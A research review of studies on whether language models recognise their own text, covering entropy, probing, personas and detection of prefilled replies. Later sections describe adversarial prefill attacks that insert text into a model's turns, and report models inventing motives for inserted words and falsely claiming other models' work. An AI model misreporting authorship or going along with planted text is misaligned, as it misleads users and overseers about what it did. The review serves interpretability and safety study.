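The best models of late 2026 are much better at naming a text's source. In *Frontier models need only one text*, researchers collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They asked newer models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the near-chance results from 2025 are out of date for these developers' texts. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. Models usually mistook text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's and text by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's, perhaps because the Chinese models had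 trained on those assistants' replies.

Claude Opus 5.5 could use this knowledge to recognize its own text indirectly, by judging that a text sounds like Anthropic's models and using the fact that Claude is one of them. It would then also label text by other Claude models as its own, and probably much of Kimi K3's. A model doesn't need to have written a text to use this method, since Gemini identifies Anthropic's texts in the same way.

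### Why another model's text is harder

Sceptical and positive studies disagree partly because they compared different things. According to St. Amand and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the studies with positive results all included human text, while the two sceptical ones, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* and *Know Thyself?*, used only other models' text for comparison. The tests by St. Amand and colleagues and by Barkhordar and Thapa also used no human text.

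Assistants share much of their training data and learn from raters with similar tastes, so each token gives less evidence about which assistant wrote it than about whether a human did. If a model's text gives 0.05 nats of evidence per token against a human author but only 0.01 against another assistant, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 92 tokens on average in the first case and 460 in the second.

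Length alone isn't enough for a model to recognise its own text, since models often fail to tell assistants apart even though trained classifiers do it well. To reject another assistant's text, a model needs information about how its own style differs from that assistant's. Without labelled examples, it must have learned this in training, which may predate the other assistant.

A preference for better writing can also help a model pick out its own text from human text. In the tests with news summaries, it would often have led a model to choose its own summary over a clipped human highlight. Success against human text could therefore come from this preference as well as from spotting machine text.

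### Spotting machine text without training

Early chat models were poor at recognizing machine text of any kind. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 models each write 1,000 texts. The same models, with no special training, then labelled these and 1,000 human texts as human or machine. Average accuracy was 52% for the models from 2023 and early 2024, and 94% for those from 2026. The oldest models labelled nearly everything as human, and the middle generation labelled too many human texts as machine. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 99%.

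Models in this test were not consistently better at detecting their own text than other models' text. A few did slightly better on their own and a few slightly worse. The models had to judge whether a machine had written the text, not whether they had written it themselves, so the results don't rule out self-recognition. But they do show that newer models can tell their own text from human text without a consistent advantage in detecting it.

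Newer models probably do better because their training data contains far more AI text, some of it labeled as such. The blogger n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, tested this idea on 50 human and 50 AI passages, with funding from Pangram. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, while GPT and Claude models from early 2026 exceeded 90%. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 85% when the prompt included four labeled examples of each kind, so it could already tell the two styles apart but needed the examples to identify which was AI.

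Labeled examples might help the Llama 3 base model in the same way. A low score without examples may mean only that the model hasn't learned the label.

The newest models match specialized detectors. According to *Frontier models need only one text*, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. The paper also reports results for 72 models that were asked who had written the prose in a smaller sample. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

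### Recognizing oneself or recognizing a machine

A model's scores against several kinds of rival can show which method it uses. The table gives the scores each method would produce if the model followed it perfectly.

| Method | Against a person | Against a stronger model | Against a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims machine text | Right | Guesses | Guesses |
| Claims the better text | Depends on the writer | Wrong | Right |
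| Claims the longer text | Right if its own is longer | Right if its own is longer | Right if its own is longer |
| Knows its own style | Right | Right | Right |

Models both recognise their own writing and go by cues such as quality and length, so a fair test should compare a model's text with other texts of similar quality and length, as well as some that are clearly better. If a model claimed its own text even when it was weaker and shorter, that would be strong evidence that it recognises its own style. DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 instead claimed the better, longer texts that they hadn't written.

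A model may recognise its own style no better than another model would. Researchers can check this by asking another model to identify the first one's text. Barkhordar and Thapa's results allow a rough comparison for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. Haiku picked its own code over DeepSeek's 84% of the time, and an outside model, Grok-Code-Fast-1, correctly identified Haiku's code 82% of the time. DeepSeek picked its own code only 31% of the time, but Grok-Code-Fast-1 identified it 69% of the time.

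A model might recognise its own text more easily if it still had access to what it had meant to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that models can compare text in their own turn with their earlier internal plans. They can't do this when the text is pasted into a user's message in a new conversation. St. Amand and colleagues came closest to restoring this ability when they placed a single reply in the assistant's turn, right after the original request. In this format, models' estimated accuracy at telling their own replies from those of an equally strong model averaged only 51.6%, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 54.4%.

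## Does a model register its own text without being asked?

A model may process its own text differently from other text even if it can't identify the author. Researchers test this by measuring the model's predictions and activations as it reads, without mentioning authorship. Identical tokens produce identical activations whoever wrote them, so these measurements can only detect a response to features of the text, such as its style or how well the model predicts it.

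### Certainty about the next token

G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of models' predictions at each token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large chat model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on English web text. A prediction that gives one token a probability of 99.7% and another 0.3% has an entropy of 0.02 nats, so the model was almost certain of most tokens in its replies.

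People wrote most of the web text, but it differed from the replies in other ways too. Only the replies were in chat format, and an answer to a simple question may be easier to continue than a random web page, whoever wrote it.

A better-controlled test used replies from five chat models, including Llama, to the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes. Llama read each reply in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without any chat format. Its entropy was lowest on its own replies in all three cases, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on the chat version's replies as on the other models' replies.

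All five chat models then read all the replies, placed in the assistant's turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies, so the effect can't be explained by one model's writing being easier for every reader to continue. If the lowest value were equally likely to fall on any of the five models' replies, this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries. The pattern also held when all five models wrote and read as pirates, and when they did so as scientists.

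Plain sampling doesn't guarantee that a model's entropy will be lower on its own text. It makes the text's average surprisal equal to the model's entropy, but both can be high or low. G. and Lindsey describe the drop in entropy as implicit recognition, but it could also come from habit. A post-trained model opens, orders and closes its answers in fixed ways, so when it reads its own reply, the next step is usually familiar. Another assistant's reply departs from those habits and leaves the model less sure how to continue. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent who wrote the text.

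None of the matched tests used human replies, which leaves a gap in the evidence on human text:

| Text compared with the model's own replies | Same questions | Same format | Human authors | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | No | No | Mostly | Much higher |
| Other assistants' replies | Yes | Yes | No | Higher for all five models |
| People's replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No measurement |

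Researchers could fill in the last row by placing people's answers to the same questions in the assistant's turn, matching their length to the model's answers, and running both the chat and base versions on them. The gap would probably be larger than with other assistants, whose style is closer to the model's own. But a famous human text that the model has memorized could have lower entropy than the model's own replies.

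### Model size and training stage

G. and Lindsey compared 11 chat models in four size classes. Models with about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own replies as on other models', or slightly higher. The gap grew with each size class, and at about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats higher on other models' replies. This is equivalent to a model choosing, in effect, among 11% to 49% more equally likely tokens when it reads another model's text.

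The comparison may understate the effect in small models. Every model read its own replies and those of the original five, which had 27 to 72 billion parameters. A small model's replies may be less coherent than a large one's, so they may be harder to continue even for the model that wrote them. Only the test with five large models checked the effect in both directions.

The researchers tested four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to find out when the effect appears in training. Each checkpoint read its own replies and those of the five chat models.

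| Training completed | Assistant's turn | User's turn | No chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower on own text | Higher on own text | Higher on own text |
| Preference training | Lower on own text | Lower on own text | Lower on own text |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, wider gap | Lower, wider gap | Lower, wider gap |

The effect appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had trained on any of its own text, so lower entropy doesn't require such training. The training might still be needed to answer questions about authorship correctly. G. and Lindsey didn't test this, because they didn't ask the Olmo checkpoints who had written the replies.

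They suggest the effect may build on itself. Post-training makes the model more confident when predicting the assistant's turn, so its replies contain fewer surprising tokens, and this unsurprising text makes its next predictions even more confident.

### How surprise changes entropy

The second step of that explanation is testable. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context in which the model's next-token prediction had entropy H. They appended one token, choosing in turn from 20 ranks between the most likely token and much less likely ones, and measured the entropy H′ of the following prediction. If S is the surprisal of the appended token, the results roughly fit a straight line:

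(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

S − H, surprisal minus entropy, averages zero when a model samples plainly. In the weather example, where H is 1.33 nats, "grey" is less surprising than expected, so (S − H)/H is −0.31, while for "sugary" it is +1.94. With an invented slope of a = 0.2 and β = 0, entropy would fall by 6% after "grey" and rise by 39% after "sugary".

The slope a was similar for the chat model at the start of a reply and for both the chat and base models on web text. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat. So at the start of a reply, entropy drops even after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. This may be partly because the first word of an answer settles how the answer will begin. The web passages had no comparable starting point, so the difference in β may reflect position as well as chat format.

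If the base model responds to surprise in much the same way, it is odd that it shows no gap between its own text and other text. This may be because pretraining balances average surprisal against entropy, so text by others does not consistently raise a base model's entropy. Once post-training upsets that balance, such text would be more surprising on average than the model's predictions imply, and the model's entropy would rise.

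Steering supports the claim that surprise causes the change. G. and Lindsey grouped tokens by surprisal, averaged the activations in each group, and shifted the model's activations towards one of these averages in the first half of its 80 layers. Shifting towards low surprisal lowered the output's entropy, and shifting towards high surprisal raised it, by about as much as the groups differed. When they grouped tokens by entropy instead, over a range of 0.93 nats, steering moved the output's entropy by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats.

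Steering shows that the surprise representation can control entropy, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between own and foreign text the representation explains. G. and Lindsey say they traced only part of the effect. One could estimate the share more directly by removing only the surprise signal while a model reads another model's reply and measuring how much of the gap closes.

Entropy also changes as a text gets longer. When the Llama base model wrote at a low temperature, its entropy gradually fell, as the theory predicts for a text made of unsurprising tokens, but at a temperature of 1 it stayed roughly level. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that the effective number of next-token choices shrank as the output went on in both the base and chat versions of Llama-3-70B. Comparisons of a model's own text with human text therefore need passages of similar length.

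Other activations also changed with the source of the text. When the chat model read web text, the directions in its activations that tracked surprisal and entropy mostly resembled the base model's. When it read its own replies, the directions were different. To check whether the chat format was responsible, the researchers kept the format but replaced the assistant's replies with ones from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for the model's own replies were still almost at right angles to those for Qwen's. But Qwen was more than 20 times smaller than the chat model, so the difference may partly reflect the quality of its replies.

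### Topics chosen in advance

A model could also notice foreign text because it had been about to write something else. G. and Lindsey studied this with eight pairs of requests. In each pair, one request left the topic open ("Think of a food") and the other named it ("Describe haggis"). They sampled 50 answers to each open request at a temperature of 1. In all eight cases, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B covered fewer topics than the base version and gave its most common topic more often.

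Next, they prefilled the responses to both requests with the first few words of the chat model's answer to the specific one, such as "Haggis is". In all eight cases, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request, where these words were off-policy. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a choice it would otherwise have left open.

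G. and Lindsey conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before its first word. The 50 samples alone don't prove that, since a model can strongly favor one topic and still choose it as it writes. "Haggis is" is also an abrupt way to answer "Think of a food", so the unusual opening, rather than the topic, may cause part of the rise in entropy.

The researchers looked for the stored plan more directly by asking the model whether its answer had a prefill. They told it that there was a 50% chance of a prefill and asked it to answer the request first, then analyze its answer and give a verdict. In a transformer, each position stores numbers called keys and values, which later positions read through attention. While the model prepared its verdict, the researchers replaced the keys and values at the user's request with those from the paired request, to change what the model could retrieve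 about it. They left the answer's keys and values unchanged.

When the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers changed the stored request to one about haggis, the model wrongly reported a prefill. The researchers had to try the swap at different moments to produce this error in all eight pairs, since swapping at the first generated token worked in only five. The reverse swap made the model miss real prefills. In the five pairs where the model had reliably detected short prefills, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

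The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model makes this comparison when it has to give a verdict. The researchers also split the swap's effect into two parts, one along the surprise and entropy directions and one containing everything else. The part along those directions left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The change in entropy and the stated verdict therefore depend on different information inside the model.

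It is less certain that the model compares its answer with a private plan. The keys and values at the request depend only on the request and the instructions before it, so they can't record which topic the model later drew at random. They could contain a favorite topic, or only the request itself. Even a reader with no plan would notice that an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis. To test whether the model uses a favorite, researchers could collect answers in which it happened to draw an unusual food. If it compares these answers with a favorite, it should often wrongly suspect that they were prefilled.

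### Separating a model's summaries from human ones

Research on activations does include a direct comparison with human text. For *LLM Self-Recognition*, four small chat models summarized 8,192 BBC articles that already had human summaries, in one or two sentences each. Each model then read both sets of summaries while the researchers recorded the activations at one layer. They averaged the activations over all tokens to get a single list of numbers, r, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to calculate a score:

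score = w · r + b

Here w contains one weight for each number in r, and b is a constant. Training fitted w and b on 80% of the data to separate the model's own summaries from the human ones, and the rest was kept for testing. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of a simple rule that attributes the summary with lower perplexity to the model.

| Model | Probe, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Probe, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
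|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

Perplexity worked almost perfectly when the prompt with the article came first. Without that prompt, it was close to chance for the Llama models and well below 50% for Ministral. Whoever wrote it, a summary is full of names and events that are hard to predict without the article, and in one or two sentences these can easily outweigh differences in style. The probe worked nearly as well without the article as with it.

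To rule out simple explanations, the researchers converted all summaries to lowercase, removed punctuation and kept only the pairs closest in length. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Probes trained on one section of the news, such as business or entertainment, had an AUROC of at least 99.4% on every other section. Performance was nearly the same at every layer after the first, so the information doesn't depend on the later layers.

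However, the probe may have learned what machine-written summaries look like in general. Its training examples came only from people and one model, so nothing required it to distinguish that model from others. The Llama-3.1-8B probe was 98.7% accurate on Ministral's summaries, slightly higher than its 98.0% on Llama-3.1-8B's own. The probes trained on the three Llama models were at least 93% accurate on every other model's summaries. Only the Ministral probe's accuracy fell substantially, to between 77% and 81% on the Llama models' summaries.

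When a model could see the article, human summaries were nearly always more surprising to it than its own. If excess surprise raises entropy in the way G. and Lindsey found, a human summary in the assistant's turn should leave a chat model less certain of what comes next, though researchers have not tested this. Ministral and the smaller Llama models might show little of this effect, since the entropy gap was small or absent in models of their size.

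### Information that a model doesn't use

The probe was trained on about 13,000 labeled summaries, while the language model had no labels. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation doesn't use.

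In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) measured how much the information a probe uses can differ from the information the model uses. Their probe judged whether statements were true, using activations from the chat model Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into many features and ranked these once by importance to the probe and once by influence on the model's own output. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked as important to both the probe and the model reversed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Switching off an equal number of features important only to the probe reversed 6%, and switching off random features reversed 1%.

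*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a similar split when it tested six open base models and their post-trained versions on German texts written by people and by AI. The AI texts came from other models, so the study tested whether models can tell AI text from human text, not whether they recognize their own. The table converts Laubrock's sensitivity scores to AUROC. Its last two rows show the models' preference for the answer "AI" over "human".

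| Method | Short chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.89 | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| Probe on activations, median | 0.83 | 0.97 | Above 0.99 |
| Answers of post-trained Qwen3 8B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Answers of post-trained Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers were often close to guessing or ranked the texts in the wrong order. Qwen3's AUROC of 0.24 means that it usually leaned more towards "AI" for a human text than for an AI text. Its answers depended on features of the text, but it linked those features to the wrong author. When both were given the same prompt, the post-trained version did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons.

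The information didn't require a language model either. A classifier that counted words and word pairs matched or beat the probes. On the chat messages, a probe on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it) did about as well. Any network that passes the words of a text from layer to layer will contain this information. *LLM Self-Recognition* didn't compare its probes with word counts, so its near-perfect scores may also come from the words alone.

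Laubrock's probes also failed on other kinds of text. Probes on two versions of Gemma 3 separated the newspaper segments well but had an AUROC of about 0.37 on chat messages, which is below chance, so features typical of AI text in news were more common in the human chats. The probes in *LLM Self-Recognition* worked across news topics, but every text was a short summary in a journalistic style. A model would need a more general signal to recognize its own text in stories, code and conversation.

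A little training can teach a model to use the information in its answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts. Its answers reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the newspaper segments and 0.84 on the textbook summaries, which came from different sources. With random labels, the answers stayed close to guessing on both. On chat messages, the model trained with correct labels scored only 0.34, because it had learned which features went with the label "AI" in news and applied the same rule to chat, where it was wrong.

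### Personas and memorized text

Entropy still somewhat affects what models say about authorship, but not in a simple way. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarize 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then judged whether it had written each summary, both as its default assistant and under each persona. When the judging persona was the one that had written the summary, the model gave an average probability of 0.78 that it was the author.

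As the default assistant, it was less likely to claim a persona's summaries when this difference in entropy was larger:

ΔH = H(assistant reading the text) − H(persona reading the text)

The correlation was −0.81. Across the 22 personas, the assistant's claims also fell as its average activations got farther from the persona's (correlation −0.88). These averages came from the fifth of 80 layers, so the difference was already present early in the network.

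Low entropy isn't enough for this model to classify a text as its own, since it classified the famous passages it had memorized as not its own. Relying on entropy would have given the wrong answer for those passages, so the model must have used something else, possibly information it had learned about who wrote them.

When the model judged texts as another character, the results were lopsided. As a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For distinctive characters like these, the best predictor of whether the model claimed a text was how much less uncertain it was about that text as the character than as the default assistant. G. also tried 22 other personas as the reference point, and the assistant ranked among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

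G. suggests that the model runs something like a likelihood-ratio test, with the assistant as the alternative author. That explanation doesn't work when the assistant is the judge, because it would be comparing its predictions with themselves. The base model's predictions could have stood in for a human writer's, but in G.'s test the base model ranked only between 11th and 19th among the possible reference points for characters close to the assistant. How the assistant distinguishes its own text from human text therefore remains unexplained.

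G. also steered the model as it judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 human ones. Without steering, the average probability it assigned to being the author was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones. Shifting all activations along a direction related to entropy raised both averages to about 0.99, and shifting them the other way lowered both to about 0.05. The effect came mainly from the tokens before the summary. When G. shifted only the summary's tokens, a strong shift in either direction made the model deny its own text, and neither made it claim human text. The direction Ackerman and Panickssery found in a smaller Llama model also mattered more for making a claim about authorship than for processing the text being judged.

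These results are compatible with the finding that surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict "prefilled". In that test, the model judged the start of its own answer and could compare it with the request. Here, it judged a summary in a user's message and had no earlier request to compare it with.

### Writing, reading and role labels

A model's predictions also depend on the purpose the prompt gives the text. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the Llama-3.1-8B base model write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed the poems back to the model after either a reworded request to write a poem or a request to rate one, and compared each token's probability with its original value.

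In the first experiment, the average difference was 0.010 after the reworded request and 0.034 after the request for a rating. Across five models and a wider range of prompts, requests for a rating changed the probabilities 1.5 to 2.1 times as much as reworded requests did. Two of the five were base models, so the effect doesn't depend on post-training. In all five, the difference was largest at the beginning of the poem and shrank as the context included more of it.

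The experiment shows that a change of purpose can alter a model's predictions even when the words stay the same. Part of the change may come from a mismatch with the task, since a request for a rating can make a model predict an opinion instead of a poem. The overall shift was small, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the original and new probabilities. Every poem was the model's own, so the experiment didn't test how models respond to text by others. An experiment that presented a model's own text as something to write and human text as something to read would mix the effect of purpose with the effect of authorship.

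G. found a similar fading effect with personas. The model wrote an answer as a character, such as a noir detective, then read it under the instruction to be a helpful assistant. The average surprisal of the first 20 tokens was two to three times higher than under the original instruction, and the difference had narrowed by token 80. The missing prompt therefore raises surprisal most at the beginning, as the theory of likelihood ratios predicts.

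Conversation labels have an effect of their own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put identical messages in the assistant's, user's or system's turn, so the models could only respond to the label. In 13 of 25 open models, activations distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. When asked, seven of those 13 also answered that they had written it, and none of the other 12 did.

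The researchers also tested whether models use this label without being asked who wrote the text. In a guessing game, one message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. The model should wait for the user to guess if the message was in the assistant's turn, and guess if it was in the user's turn. Five models or modes could play the game under at least one version of the rules. In each, editing a few activation directions that carried the label changed which role the model took.

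These messages didn't have to be the model's own writing, so the model was recognizing a role rather than a style. The matched entropy tests kept the role fixed, so a label can't explain why each model was most certain on its own replies. In ordinary use, though, text in the assistant's role is usually also in the model's own style. A human reply in the assistant's turn can give the model conflicting evidence, because the label marks the text as the model's own but the words may not fit its predictions.

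## Can a model tell when its earlier replies were written by someone else?

Researchers have tested whether models notice prefills by asking them who wrote the inserted text and by checking whether they go along with it. The results differ considerably between models, and whether a model notices a prefill is largely separate from whether it goes along with it.

### An odd word and a planted concept

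*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test on Anthropic's Claude models. The model read a sentence and had to answer immediately with the word the sentence brought to mind. The researcher, Jack Lindsey, replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident.

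Lindsey then recorded the model's activations as it was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words to get a pattern for the concept of bread. When he added this pattern to Opus 4.1's activations as it processed the sentence before the inserted answer, the model disowned the word less often. It sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word. The effect depended on planting the matching concept, and planting it after the inserted answer didn't work. The paper shows the rates only in charts, where Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 have the largest drops and many other models have smaller ones. Each model's drop is the largest over all the layers and strengths he tried, so it probably overstates the typical effect. The paper's often quoted figure of about 20% comes from a different test, in which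 models had to notice a planted concept.

A model could judge its earlier answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. It could also look up the prediction it had made at the time, which the paper calls its intention. This experiment changed only the stored activity, not the text, so the model's verdict must depend partly on that activity. But the planted pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, in which case a model that judged the answer afresh would also find it reasonable. The swaps of stored requests that G. and Lindsey made in Llama-3.1-70B leave the same question open.

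Under either explanation, the model checks whether a word was expected rather than who wrote it. It might therefore mistake an unlikely word it sampled for someone else's, and it would treat an inserted word that matched its prediction as its own.

Open models may be worse at this. *LLMs fail to reliably self-report adversarial prefill attacks, study finds*, an automated news summary from PulseAugur, reports that ten open-weight chat models claimed to have intended about 27% of the replies that attackers had started for them, and that none reliably recognized such replies. That figure means little without the rate at which the models claimed replies they had written themselves.

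### Inserting an opinion

A random word is easy to spot, but *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* used text that a model might plausibly have written. GPT-5 wrote about 1,500 harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, in seven wordings each. For each of eight models, the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered the same way all seven times.

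They then inserted an argument for one of the two options. The argument was either reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, about the first 25 words of the answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by the user asking for a final choice. In the main test, the tested model had written this text itself when instructed to argue for the given option, so the text was the model's own sample, but off-policy.

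The researchers recorded a detection when the model, asked afterwards, answered that some of its earlier text was not its own. They recorded "resistance" when the model's final position differed from the inserted one, which usually meant that it had reverted to its normal answer. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual choice:

| Inserted text | Flagged as foreign | Flagged, but went along | Reverted without flagging |
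|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 missed most insertions but never flagged an untouched reply as someone else's, so its balanced accuracy was between 55% and 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on two of the three types of insertion, flagging 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings, with a false alarm rate of at most 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged anything.

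Detection scores depend heavily on how the question is asked. The standard question explained what a prefill attack is and required an immediate answer. Opus 4.5's scores were lower in every condition when a plainer question asked whether it had written every word of its earlier turns. Scores were higher when the model could reason first or was given a list of signs to look for, with balanced accuracy on complete earlier replies rising from near chance to about 70%.

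Under the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning, but the way it was inserted may have made it easier to detect. The researchers couldn't insert text into the model's real, hidden reasoning through Anthropic's interface, so they put it in the visible reply, after a marker that opens a block of reasoning. When Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mostly this marker, which it rarely writes in reply to a casual question.

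The marker may not fully explain how the model detected inserted reasoning, though, because the untouched replies that the paper prints for comparison contain it too. When the model could reason first, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning was 96%, so it must have labeled at most 8% of untouched replies as not its own. If all the untouched replies contained the marker, something else must have helped the model tell the two kinds apart, and the marker was partly an explanation it produced afterwards.

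Warning Opus 4.5 in advance that its turns might contain inserted text raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. The warning also made the model abandon its own position more often when its earlier reply was untouched, from 1% of the time to 12%.

### Noticing and reverting

Models that detected more insertions did not tend to revert more often. The correlation between balanced detection accuracy and resistance was 0.08 across all models, types of insertion and directions of argument.

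But that number compares groups of trials, so it doesn't show that flagging and reverting are unrelated within a single model. The table above suggests they are related in Opus 4.5, which reverted in about 68% of cases when it flagged inserted reasoning (23 of 34) and 38% when it didn't (25 of 66). The gap is similar for complete earlier replies, but there is no gap for inserted openings.

The researchers asked about authorship only after the model had answered, so reverting could have helped the model notice the insertion, rather than the reverse. If the model argues for saltwater aquariums in its reasoning and then answers "freshwater", it can notice the contradiction when it looks back. About half of Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging an earlier reply cited such a contradiction.

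To find out what drives detecting and reverting, the researchers had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its argument. They also compared text that argued for a model's usual choice with text that argued against it. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of each response for the four models that detected insertions better than chance.

| Model | Detecting: another model's wording | Detecting: contrary opinion | Reverting: another model's wording | Reverting: contrary opinion |
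|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | × 4.7 | × 1.7 | × 1.6 | × 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | × 5.7 | × 1.8 | × 1.1 | × 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 23 | × 1.7 | × 0.7 | × 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | × 1.0 | × 3.7 | × 0.6 | × 14 |

Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 10% chance of detection to about 34%. For the Claude models, detection depends mostly on style, while reverting depends mostly on opinion. (The 1.6 for Opus 4.5 nearly disappears in a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions, and the 1.7 for Haiku could be chance.) Gemini 3 Flash didn't respond to style at all, so its detections were probably triggered by opinions it doesn't usually express.

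The Claude models flagged another model's wording much more often than their own, even though both versions made the same argument in the same place. This is some of the best evidence that a model can use its own style to judge authorship. But the rewording also added a second round of editing, which may leave its own traces, so the result doesn't show that the models know their style precisely.

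In a more extreme test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the inserted text in pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 then flagged 93% of it and Sonnet 4.5 nearly all of it. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076 pirate passages and answered each time that all of its earlier text was genuine. With cutesy internet slang instead, Gemma 3 27B's detection rate was 96%, up from near zero in the main test, but DeepSeek V3's was only 7.5%. Some models that seem unable to detect insertions may therefore only need a larger difference in style. Such text can also draw a model into playing a role, which makes these rates hard to compare with those from the other tests.

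A model can revert to its usual answer without judging who wrote the inserted text. If its preference is stable, it keeps assigning that answer a high probability and can return to it after a few inserted sentences. In one case, an inserted opening praised color-coded folders over text labels. Opus 4.5 finished the sentence and went on, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". It reverted more often when its earlier preference had been more consistent, but its detection rate hardly changed.

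Resistance and detection diverged further on a set of 331 higher-stakes items about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, and its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. When the model reverted, it almost never disowned the inserted text. Instead, it blamed a leading question or apologized for its own mistake. After an inserted reply that condemned waking a niece for school, it wrote, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree".

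In Lindsey's experiment, the model similarly made up reasons for having thought of "bread". A model that accepts inserted text as its own may also invent a motive for writing it, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the model wrote the text.

### Success, misconduct and stray tags

The preference questions are short and artificial. For a more realistic test, the researchers had six models fix software bugs, carry out office tasks as agents and hold everyday chats. They then showed each model some of its own transcripts and some from others, and asked who had written the assistant's turns. When a Claude model was the judge, they left out transcripts by other Claude models. The table shows some of the balanced accuracies for four wordings of the question.

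| Model and transcripts | Basic question | No mention of insertion | Reason first | Signs explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 80% | 54% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 54% | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2, coding | 41% | 42% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, chats | 52% | 55% | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, chats | 74% | 54% | 66% | 73% |

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that the models rely on whatever cues a particular kind of transcript offers, and it identifies two cues that have little to do with authorship. If the models had a general ability to recognize their own turns, it should not disappear when the subject changes from code to chat, or when the model gets time to reason.

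GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim coding transcripts as their own when the fix had worked. When shown a bug that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed, Gemini claimed the work and added, "I remember the whole thinking process". Similarly, in tests with pairs of texts, models tend to claim the better answer.

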